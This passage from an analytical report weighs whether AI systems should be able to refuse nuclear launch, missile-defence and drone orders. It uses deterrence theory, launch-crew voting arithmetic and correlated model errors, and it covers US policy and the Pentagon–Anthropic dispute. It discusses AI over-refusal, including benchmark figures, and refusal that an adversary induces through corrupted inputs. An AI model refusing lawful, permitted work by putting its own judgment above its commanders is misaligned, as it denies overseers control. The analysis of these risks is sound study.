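But if both reports pass through one faulty computer, they count as a single report. The probability that the warning is false is then about 91% in peacetime and 9% in the crisis, and the machine should refuse in both cases. In 1979 and 1980 the officers avoided this problem because they could see some of the sensor data directly as well as NORAD's processed version.

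### How a refusal can cost lives before any order

So far Cr has included only the harm that follows a refusal. According to the deterrence argument, most of the loss comes before any refusal. An enemy considering a nuclear attack has something to gain if nobody retaliates and a great deal to lose if somebody does, so its decision depends on how likely it thinks retaliation is. If it learns that a machine in the launch chain sometimes refuses valid orders, it will think retaliation less likely and find an attack more attractive. The machine could therefore lead to millions of deaths even if it never receives an order.

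The size of this effect depends on how much the refusals change the enemy's calculation. Let G be what the enemy would gain without retaliation, H what it would lose with it, and p the chance of retaliation. Attacking pays if (1 − p) × G > p × H, which rearranges to

p < G / (G + H).

If the enemy would lose 99 times as much from retaliation as it could gain from an attack, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 1%.

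Suppose the enemy puts p at 90%. If a machine wrongly refuses 5% of valid orders, p falls to 85.5%. This changes the enemy's decision only if G is between about six and nine times H, meaning that the enemy values victory at several times everything it would lose in a nuclear war. If p starts at 10%, as it might when the threat protects a distant ally, the same refusal rate lowers it to 9.5%, which changes the decision only if H is between 9 and about 9.5 times G. A small, random refusal rate therefore matters only to an enemy that was already close to attacking.

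Real enemies do not know p to within five percentage points, because they have to guess whether the president will respond, whether the communications will work and how many missiles will survive. A country that deliberately keeps its plans ambiguous, as Hays describes, has already decided that deterrence can work despite some doubt.

The argument from deterrence is much stronger against refusals that an enemy can cause. A machine that wrongly refuses one order in twenty in tests might refuse every order if the attacker corrupts its data first. AI Frontiers notes that making AI systems resistant to this kind of manipulation has proved very hard. If the enemy believes it can bring p close to zero, deterrence fails however well the machine did in tests. Deterrence also fails if the enemy knows of a situation in which the machine always refuses, because the enemy can choose to attack in that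 situation.

Deterrence also affects how to judge the machine as a whole. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that mistaken launch orders come once in 10,000 years and the machine would catch half of them. It would then prevent one mistaken launch in 20,000 years. If a mistaken launch and a real attack lead to equally bad wars, the machine saves lives as long as it leads to fewer than one extra attack in those 20,000 years. Nobody can measure risks that small, so the argument has to depend on whether an enemy could exploit the machine.

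### Once deterrence has failed

The opposing argument is that once the warheads have landed, retaliation can no longer prevent the attack and would mostly kill civilians who had no part in the decision to attack. It might save some lives by destroying missiles the enemy has kept in reserve or by discouraging a further attack. But retaliation against cities would save few or no lives, so Cr for that order would be close to zero.

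Together, these two arguments produce a paradox. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) illustrates it with an imaginary nation that believes only a sincere threat of nuclear retaliation will prevent an attack, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. The nation also knows that carrying out the threat would be wrong. Retaliation would punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but it would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to end the human race.

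Kavka argued that nuclear deterrence is an exception to the widely accepted principle that if an act is wrong, intending to do it is also wrong. An intention can have effects of its own, and intending to retaliate will probably prevent a catastrophe without anyone being harmed. It is therefore right to form the intention, although it would be wrong to act on it. This leads to a second paradox, because a good and rational person who knows he will have conclusive reasons not to retaliate cannot sincerely intend to do so. He could form the intention only by becoming less good or less rational.

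David Gauthier reached a different conclusion in his 1984 paper on deterrence. As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier held that if forming an intention serves a person best, the intention is rational and so is acting on it, even when the act itself does him no good. On this view, a leader who has rationally threatened to retaliate should retaliate if the threat fails. Gauthier later withdrew part of this. In MacIntosh's reading, Gauthier's 1994 theory still supports keeping promises to cooperate but no longer supports carrying out threats. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) acknowledges that he sometimes departed significantly from his earlier work.

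The philosopher David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, though he admired Gauthier's paper and agreed with him that many cases of deterrence involve no paradox. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if some prior commitment made retaliation certain. But an enemy doing the sum above needs only a high enough chance of retaliation, not certainty. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, believes there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence, but that the wrongful intention behind it is not one of them.

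I find Kavka's position more convincing than Gauthier's early one, since a threat's past usefulness does not seem a good reason to kill millions of people. But if a machine built to act on Kavka's conclusion refused every retaliation order because retaliation no longer helps, and the enemy found out, p would be zero and the threat would fail. A leader can keep quiet about what he would do, and may not know himself, but software has to contain the answer, and an enemy might steal a copy.

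A machine can refuse forged orders, orders based on a false alarm and plainly unlawful orders without removing the threat of lawful retaliation, but it removes that threat if its refusals also depend on whether retaliation would do any good.

The Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, so it built the Perimeter system. As *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes it, Perimeter allowed a few officers in a deep bunker to launch rockets that would send launch orders to the remaining missiles, but only under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. This made retaliation more certain but left very few people who could refuse.

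### Human refusal

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a US Air Force officer who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to launch Minuteman missiles. He asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know, so it took him off the course and later discharged him.

Hering's question still has no good answer, because the codes on a launch order show only that it came from the president. The Air Force had a reason not to want officers deciding such things alone in a bunker, since a crew that waits to be convinced may commit a false refusal. But removing him also showed the other trainees that asking could get them removed too.

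Senior commanders have been more willing to say they would refuse. At the 2017 Senate hearing where Feaver testified, Robert Kehler, a retired head of US Strategic Command, said the military would not carry out an illegal nuclear order. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know. A few days later General John Hyten, then the head of the command, told a conference in Canada that he would tell the president if an order was illegal, and they would work out a legal alternative.

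These statements deserve some weight because both men knew the procedures well, but they cover only part of the problem. They concern illegal orders, and an order based on a convincing false alarm would look like lawful self-defence. They also come from people near the top. American law does not require the president to obtain a general's agreement, and the crews who would turn the keys receive a coded message with no explanation, so they have almost nothing on which to base a refusal.

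There are no published figures on how often crews would comply with a real order. Drills show whether crews can follow the procedure in time, not whether they would follow it if they believed it would kill millions of people. The 1983 film *WarGames* opens with a fictional secret test in which a fifth of the crews fail to launch.

The best-known human refusal came during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after American ships forced a Soviet submarine to dive and its captain became convinced that war had begun. According to a news report held by the National Security Archive, the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but three officers had to agree and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Survivors' accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing. Moscow had not ordered a launch, so firing would have been first use on the captain's own initiative. Arkhipov also had advantages that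 a missile crew lacks. He was in the same room as the captain, could argue with him, and knew as much as he did about what was happening outside.

### Whether an AI belongs in the chain

The most defensible proposal is for an AI that can only block a launch. It could not start a war by itself, and the worst it could do directly is refuse a valid order. It would not fear dying in the next half hour or lose its career for asking Hering's question. Hill and Gerras (2026) argue that an AI designed to limit risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person advised by an AI. But they are writing mainly about fast conventional war, where thousands of decisions overwhelm the people making them, whereas a president has one decision to make.

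Such an AI would be most useful for launch on warning, where people have the least time and a false alarm could do the most harm. It could check whether any sensor had detected the missiles, as the officers did in 1980, and refuse if none had.

The first difficulty is that an AI's estimate of q would be a guess, since there is almost nothing to calibrate it against. Messmer adds that an AI trained on other crises may misread a nuclear one. Language models also reacted very differently to the same pressures in Payne's simulated crises, so a country's choice of model would matter a great deal.

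An AI that can only block launch orders could still make a launch more likely, because people may take its letting an order through as a sign that the order is sound. Shanahan worries more generally that AI will give leaders false confidence in the information before them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers working alone miss 10 false alarms in 1,000. An AI that independently catches 70% of false alarms would reduce that to three. But if the officers come to rely on the AI and start to miss 50 in 1,000 themselves, the two together miss 15, more than the officers missed without it. The AI helps only if the officers' own miss rate no more than about triples.

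New safeguards also bring new faults. The message that caused the false alarms of June 1980 was meant to test the lines to the command posts. After it failed, NORAD removed the missile count from the message. Brown told Carter, in a memo held by the National Security Archive, that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause "a real alarm to be ignored". Crews would likewise learn to ignore an AI's refusals if it refused too often in exercises.

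If a machine can refuse a launch order, somebody has to decide whether the president can overrule it. If he can, the refusal will stop only a president who is willing to accept it; otherwise, software has the final say over the country's nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never hand such a decision to a machine, and a leader who won't let a machine launch is unlikely to let one stop him. Several governments have also promised to keep the decision under human control.

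A country can get most of the benefit for launch on warning without any AI by planning to wait until warheads have landed. Nobody then has to judge in ten minutes whether a warning is true. Waiting requires submarines that can survive an attack and communications that still work after it. Hart and Goldwater noted that submarine-launched missiles could quickly destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts. Money spent protecting these would lower Cr and give everyone more time, whereas an AI with a veto would not change the deadline.

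Lawyers, commanders and ministers usually have time to object to a first use of nuclear weapons. An AI without the power to block an order might still help an officer who has doubts by recording that the order lacks a legal review or relies on a single source, so that he can point to something besides his own opinion. After a real attack, such an AI could also check whether the evidence about who launched the attack is consistent.

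Comparing NORAD's reports with the sensors' own data exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. After the second alarm of June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to make this comparison, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. A simple program could do it in a second and show every command post that no sensor had detected a missile. I think that, for now, a machine should do no more than tell everyone in the chain why a warning looks false, and leave it to them to refuse.

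## How backup crews and identical machines change the cost of one refusal

If one crew refuses a valid order and another carries it out, the refusal does no harm. The nuclear thresholds so far are based on the assumption that a refusal stops the launch, but several crews can launch the same American land-based missile. The loss from a false refusal therefore depends on how many others could carry out the order, and on whether they would refuse for the same reason.

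### How a missile squadron votes

A squadron of Minuteman III missiles has 50 missiles and five underground launch control centres, each with a crew of two. One of the centres also serves as the squadron's command post, according to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016). The National Park Service recounts that Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the 1970s, was responsible for ten missiles and was a backup for 40 more.

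Both officers in a centre must turn their switches at the same moment to send what the Air Force calls a launch vote. Wiese reports in *The myth of the big red button*, an article for the Air Force, that a launch takes one vote from each of two crews. According to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, one vote can go to any number of the squadron's missiles, so any two centres can launch all 50.

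A crew that objects can also try to block the launch by sending the missiles an inhibit command. Crews test this command every day with the real code. Wiese says that overriding it takes "multiple" other centres, but not how many, or how long one crew can delay a launch. The calculations below therefore leave inhibiting out.

They also leave out aircraft that can stand in for a centre. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the second vote can come from an airborne command post, in which case the order fails only if all five centres refuse. An aircraft can also launch the missiles without the crews, but only if a ground crew allows it or the missiles lose contact with the centres. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains that crews answer a prompt every six hours by sending their missiles a stand-down order. If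 they are ten minutes late, the missiles start listening for a command from an aircraft. A missed prompt doesn't launch the missiles by itself, and any other centre can answer it. But a machine that refused an order by shutting down might give someone else control of its missiles, whereas one that refused but kept answering the prompts might not.

### What four backups are worth

Suppose each centre refuses a valid order with probability f, independently of the others. The launch fails if at least four of the five refuse. All five refuse with probability f⁵. Exactly four refuse with probability 5 × f⁴ × (1 − f), because any of the five could be the one that complies. The chance of failure is therefore

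f⁵ + 5 × f⁴ × (1 − f).

If f is 0.1, the probability that the launch fails is 0.00001 + 0.00045, or 0.00046, so it succeeds 99.95% of the time. If f is 0.3, it still succeeds 96.9% of the time. Both values of f are invented. US Strategic Command estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, but the results are not public.

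The same formula gives the chance of stopping a wrongful order if f is instead the chance that a centre recognises the order as wrong and refuses it. If each centre does so half the time, they stop the order only 19% of the time. If each does so one time in ten, they stop about one such order in 2,200. The two-vote rule makes wrongful launches hard to stop for the same reason it makes valid ones very reliable.

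One centre's refusal changes the outcome only if exactly one of the other four complies. If each centre falsely refuses a valid order 10% of the time (f = 0.1), the chance of this is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.0036. In the invented launch-on-warning case, where a failed launch would lead to 100,000 deaths, one centre's false refusal therefore leads to 360 deaths on average. The expected harm from its wrongful compliance also falls, but by much less. If the other centres each recognise a wrongful order half the time, exactly one of them complies 25% of the time, so the expected deaths fall from 50 million to 12.5 million. The refusal threshold for that one centre falls from 0.002 to about 0.00003.

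A machine with four good backups can therefore refuse on much weaker evidence than one that acts alone. Its vote matters only when three of the other four centres have refused, and three refusals are far more likely if something is wrong with the order. But if the designers lower the threshold for refusing in all five centres, each will refuse more valid orders and become a worse backup for the others. A single refusal is 21 times as likely to be decisive at f = 0.3 as at f = 0.1, so somebody has to set the thresholds for the squadron as a whole.

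An attack that destroys some of the centres also makes each refusal more harmful. With three centres left and f at 0.1, the launch succeeds 97.2% of the time. With two left, both must comply, so the launch succeeds 81% of the time.

### One model in every centre

If the Air Force installed the same AI model in all five centres and the copies always decided alike, the five votes would amount to one. The launch would succeed 90% of the time if the model refused one valid order in ten, and 70% if it refused three in ten. This is correlated refusal, in which several systems refuse together because they share a model, data or inputs.

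If the model recognises half of all wrongful orders, the same copies stop 50% of them, compared with 19% for independent centres. Identical machines are thus less reliable for valid orders but, in this example, better at stopping wrongful ones. Once each centre recognises more than about 87% of wrongful orders, independent centres stop more of them. At 95% recognition, independent centres stop 97.7% and identical machines stop 95%.

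A country that wants to stop more wrongful orders could also require three votes to launch instead of two. Independent centres that each recognise half of the wrongful orders would then together stop half of them, just as the identical machines do, and would still carry out 99.1% of valid orders when f is 0.1. But an attack that destroyed three centres would leave the squadron unable to launch, whereas under the present rule the two survivors still could.

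The United States has 400 of these missiles, so if one squadron refuses, about 350 others and the submarines remain. Using a single model throughout the force would remove that backup too. An enemy who found an input that makes the model refuse could use it against every squadron at once, and that kind of refusal weakens deterrence the most.

### Crews are not independent either

Human crews also have much in common. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* describes crews attending the same briefing before they leave for their centres and practising launch procedures until their actions are "automatic". An old saying among the crews is that if the cook brings a launch message with your lunch and it passes the checks, you act on it. All crews receive the same order in the same format, and a crew that gets a garbled copy can ask another centre for the missing part.

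The checks confirm only that a message is genuine, so all five crews would probably carry out an order based on a false alarm. Assuming that each crew would recognise the false alarm half the time is therefore generous. Wiese explains that the Air Force also screens out people who seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered. This screening reduces false refusals, but it may also remove the officers most likely to question a mistaken order.

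Backup crews do not help if they all depend on the same failed part. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a suspected mechanical failure in one squadron disrupted communications between all five centres and their 50 missiles. The crews needed about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the problem.

### How often different models make the same errors

Recent measurements suggest that buying AI systems from different companies does only a little to keep them independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they always err together. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent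 models would.

Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation ρ among n models into an effective number of independent models, n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ). Their three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and five with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.5. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A launch centre that used a small model might be more independent of the other centres but also refuse many more valid orders.

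Larger surveys find the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when chance would give 33%, and more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. These percentages are of little use for judging launch orders, because a choice between complying and refusing has only one wrong answer. The relevant measure is how often the models err on the same order, and the Colombian test offers some evidence on that. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

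The highest correlations need some caution. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But on each question he subtracts the same outcome from every forecast, which alone makes the errors move together. A forecaster who always said 40% and another who always said 60% would have perfectly correlated errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.83, which dropped to about 0.65 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases.

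Copies of one model do not always agree, however. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small models 876 harmful requests, each under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies. Depending on the model, the decision to refuse, comply or partly comply changed at least once for 18–28% of the requests. Even at the lowest temperature, it changed for 5–12%. Engineers can therefore partly control how alike the copies are. But extra randomness would make them disagree mostly on borderline orders, and it would not correct an error the model makes every time.

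Only a few tests measure refusals directly. *FalseReject* (2025) used about 1,100 harmless prompts that look harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. Much of this overlap would be expected even if the models refused independently, because GPT-4.5 refused more than half of all the prompts. If it refused 55%, the two percentages imply that Claude refused about 48% overall and that the correlation between their refusals is about 0.4.

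Johns and colleagues, by contrast, found that refusals of military questions were "highly idiosyncratic" to each model. One model, for example, refused questions about the law of neutrality. But refusals were rare in that test, so it is hard to measure how much they overlap between models. None of these tests used launch orders or weapons, so the correlation for a real system could be well above or below 0.56.

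To see how partial correlation would affect a squadron, suppose that all five centres decide alike with probability c and otherwise decide independently, so that the correlation between any two is c. The table uses c = 0.2, the middle of Spiro's range for people, and c = 0.56, the value that Hossain and colleagues measured.

| | Independent | c = 0.2 | c = 0.56 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
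| Valid order carried out, each centre refuses 10% | 99.95% | 98.0% | 94.4% | 90% |
| Valid order carried out, each centre refuses 30% | 96.9% | 91.5% | 81.8% | 70% |
| Wrongful order stopped, each centre recognises 50% | 19% | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| Wrongful order stopped, each centre recognises 95% | 97.7% | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95% |

Even a small correlation removes much of the benefit of backups. At c = 0.2, a valid launch fails about 2% of the time, over 40 times as often as with independent centres, because nearly all the failures happen when every centre refuses together.

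### Missile defences and groups of drones

In a layered missile defence, each layer can fire without the others' agreement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three layers each have their own AI, which wrongly holds fire on 10% of real missiles and correctly does so on 90% of airliners. If the three decide independently, all of them hold fire on a real missile only 0.1% of the time, but at least one fires at an airliner 27% of the time. If they use the same model and always agree, they hold fire on 10% of missiles and fire at 10% of airliners. Whatever the error rates, identical machines let more missiles through and endanger fewer airliners than independent ones, because every independent layer is another chance to fire.

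The commander could reduce the danger to airliners by requiring two layers to agree before either fires, but the innermost layer may not have time for this.

Attack drones also need a rule for combining their decisions. Suppose ten drones attack one building, and any of them could kill the people inside. Each drone recognises a school 90% of the time and wrongly refuses a valid target 10% of the time. If the drones decide independently and act alone, all ten spare a school only 35% of the time. If any one refusal calls off the whole attack, they spare nearly every school, but only 35% of valid attacks go ahead. If calling off the attack takes three refusals, they still spare nearly every school, and 93% of valid attacks go ahead. Ten identical machines that always agree would spare 90% of schools and carry out 90% of valid attacks under any of these rules.

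Copies of one model on different drones would do better than that if they saw the building from different angles, because one might detect a playground that a wall hides from the others. Launch centres don't have this advantage when they all judge the same message. But different viewpoints don't correct errors in the information that every drone received before take-off. If the target file describes the school as a military building, as an outdated file did at Minab, and the drones give the file more weight than their camera images, all ten will probably make the same mistake.

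## How current rules treat the three missions differently

Commanders and governments already set a balance between the two errors, though rarely as a probability. In air defence, they do it through standing orders on unidentified aircraft. For autonomous weapons in general, the US Department of Defense decides which designs need approval from its most senior officials. Nuclear rules concentrate on preventing a machine from launching, and most do not cover a machine that refuses.

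### Free, tight and hold

American and NATO air defenders work under one of three weapons control orders. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at any aircraft it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. A commander can give different orders for different kinds of target, such as free for drones and tight for jets.

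The choice between weapons free and weapons tight matters only for aircraft that the crew cannot identify. In a hypothetical example, a crew has correctly identified 30 aircraft as hostile and cannot identify another 100, of which 20 are hostile and 80 are friendly.

| Order | Wrongful engagements | Missed engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 80 | 0 |
| Tight | 0 | 20 |
| Hold (no self-defence) | 0 | 50 |

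If each attacker that gets through kills five people and each friendly aircraft carries two, weapons free causes 160 deaths and weapons tight causes 100. If each attacker kills 28, as the Scud at Dhahran did, weapons tight causes 560 deaths and weapons free, still at 160, becomes the better order. The commander is in effect applying one refusal threshold to the whole group. The share of unidentified aircraft that are harmless (0.80) is above the threshold in the first case (5/7, or 0.71) and below it in the second (28/30, or 0.93).

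An AI that can refuse would need to know which order is in force. If it held fire under weapons free because an unidentified aircraft was 60% likely to be friendly, it would be replacing the commander's judgement with its own. Holding fire could still be right if the AI had learned something since the order, for instance that an airliner had strayed into the area.

The exception for self-defence makes weapons hold less restrictive than it sounds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 thought an anti-radiation missile was coming at them, so weapons hold would have allowed the shot. After Lieutenant White's death, a stricter rule required crews to get the Air Force's permission even to defend themselves. If software could apply the self-defence exception without a person, every jet it misidentified as a missile would be a permitted target under any of the three orders.

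### Which weapons need senior approval

A weapons control order can change within minutes, whereas Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, applies from the design stage onwards. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) is the directive's latest public text and differs on several relevant points from the 2012 edition it replaced, which is still easy to find online.

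Under the 2023 text, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

Some weapons are exempt from this review. The main exemption for point defence covers operator-supervised weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on staffed bases or on crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft. These weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people. Semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person chooses the target, are also exempt. A missile sent to a building that staff picked from a list therefore needs no senior review, even if the file on the building is old.

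Weapons that choose their own targets thus face less review if they defend people against sudden attack. This fits the cost rule, since a false refusal does the most harm when a missile is seconds away. But the Patriot's automatic mode is the kind of function the exemption describes, and it launched the interceptors that killed White. The exemption is limited to materiel targets, but an aircraft counts as materiel even when people are flying it, so the limit protects a soldier on foot but not the crew of a Tornado. Even if senior officials had reviewed the Patriot, they might not have caught its problems, since Hawley's written warning had been available for eleven years.

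The exemption has grown since the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), when it covered only the defence of "manned" installations and platforms. The 2023 edition added networked defence, in which the weapon may be far from the base it protects, and a separate exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which applies even if the attack is not urgent. This separate exemption is hard to reconcile with a balance based on lives, because nobody dies when a drone boat sinks, and Larry Lewis's argument for "tactical patience" applies to such craft. The department may value the boat or its mission highly enough to justify the exemption, or may trust the supervising operator to prevent mistakes.

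The directive also imposes something close to a duty to refuse, which applies even to exempt weapons. Every system must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input", so the default is to hold fire. This requirement gives little protection against misidentification, though, because a jet that the software has labelled as a missile appears to be a target within the commander's limits.

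Another provision requires the controls to show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. The officer who brought the Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 needed this information.

Software that only recommends targets falls outside the directive unless it counts as part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring systems like Maven under the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update of the definitions.

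### The 2026 memorandum and the chain of command

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The defence secretary had to issue it within 90 days, by 3 September, and must review it every year after that. CSIS notes that the policy had no fixed revision cycle before. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 edition remains the best guide to American policy.

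DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the compressed timetable. According to his office, he asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American troops, and whether the department had considered that an enemy might cause such an accident on purpose.

The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines a system as steerable if people can shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives they choose, and as controllable if they can monitor and correct it. The armed forces must ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, unless they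 have a waiver, which can last up to a year.

None of this forbids a machine to refuse. The same paragraph requires AI systems to operate in accordance with the law, and the memorandum defines the chain of command as the succession of people exercising authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". A refusal that the government has chosen, tested and can change would be compatible with all of this, but one that a supplier trained into the model and the government cannot alter probably would not. The difficult case is a model that declines an order its commanders believe to be lawful. The memorandum's emphasis on having tools available "when they matter most" suggests that its drafters worried more about false refusal than about wrongful compliance, but it does not set an error rate for either or distinguish between an interceptor and a bomber.

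### Laws on nuclear launch

In Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section is a statement of policy and carries no penalties. It names three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The third safeguard conflicts with letting a machine launch by itself, and the second could also count against a machine that refuses, because software that wrongly rejected a genuine order would interfere with validation. Section 1638 is therefore relevant to both halves of the always/never dilemma.

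A month earlier, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation was one sentence in the record of the meeting and included no means of verification. Read literally, it excludes an AI that can veto a launch as well as one that can order it, since in both cases a machine would make the final decision. I doubt either government had vetoes in mind.

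The newest proposal is a defence bill for 2027, described in Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but would still allow an AI that could only block a launch. It would probably also allow an AI that checked warning data and wrongly confirmed an attack, as long as a person then gave the order. Such an error is a likelier way for software to contribute to a nuclear war than making the launch decision itself. The ban does not cover choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

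For other weapons, the same Senate bill would write the directive's review into law. It would also require records of how a system selected its targets, and a way for operators to intervene or end an engagement. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would ban lethal force by autonomous systems without appropriate human judgement. A new repository would hold records of system failures and near misses. If it also included cases where crews or machines held fire on doubtful contacts, it would supply the evidence missing from accident reports. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work against realistic enemies, but the department proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

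The bill is not yet law, and the final version could still omit the nuclear ban. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill on 10 June 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's bill in protest at the war with Iran. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, records that the next day the Senate withdrew its motion to take up the bill. Liang describes the House committee's text as sparer and more deferential to the Pentagon. In October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House-passed version with the Senate committee's. On 4 December, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, relayed a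 Bloomberg report that leaders might release a combined package within days.

### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the missile question

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about limits that a company places on its product, which are different from refusals by the product. Both sides argued as if the same rule had to cover defensive and offensive missions.

Liang recounts that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. During the talks, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military could use the company's Claude model to help shoot down an intercontinental missile if one were launched at the United States. A defence official told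 The Washington Post that Amodei answered, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

The Pentagon had good reason to object if the official's account is right, because nobody can negotiate with a supplier while a missile is in the air. But Anthropic says it had already granted the exception, in which case no call would have been necessary. No recording has settled which account is right. It is also unclear what a language model would add to an intercept, since missile defences have had their own fire-control software for decades.

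In a March podcast interview, Michael raised a broader objection that does not depend on what Amodei said. He argued that exceptions could not solve the problem because the department cannot foresee everything it will need AI to do. A list of permitted uses makes refusal the default for anything new, and a need that nobody predicted may be urgent.

A list of exceptions can miss weapons that nobody foresaw, but the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons relies on one. Directive 3000.09 requires senior review for everything except a few named categories, and Michael holds one of the posts whose approval is required. The directive can cover unforeseen weapons because it defines the categories by purpose. A laser invented after officials wrote the exemption would still qualify if it defended a base against a sudden attack under an operator's supervision. A contract could use the same wording.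 Who judges the doubtful cases matters more, and Michael has a stronger argument there, because officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to an elected government.

In a public statement in February, Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said today's models were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the department to improve their reliability, and by his account it did not accept. In this report's terms, he thought q was too high or too poorly known. This argument is much stronger against letting a model pick targets in a city than against letting it help intercept a warhead in space, which may be why the company was prepared to treat missile defence separately.

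After Anthropic rejected the new terms, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In provisional rulings, a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the measures in late March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

By the summer, the argument had moved from one contract to rules for every supplier. Fudan University cites an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations that links the memorandum's clause on companies disabling military AI directly to this dispute. The clause gives the Pentagon most of what it wanted. The Senate committee's bill goes partly the other way, because it would require human judgement over lethal force and ban the use of AI to monitor or profile people in the United States. Michael's complaint about private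 companies deciding what the military may do would not apply to limits set by Congress.

### Are intercepts in space and lasers against drones low-risk?

In the same interview, Michael argued that some autonomous weapons are plainly low-risk. One of his examples was an autonomous intercept of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond. He suggested this would be safe because it would happen in space and the target would be coming at you. His other example was a laser that shoots down drones while the soldiers on a base are asleep.

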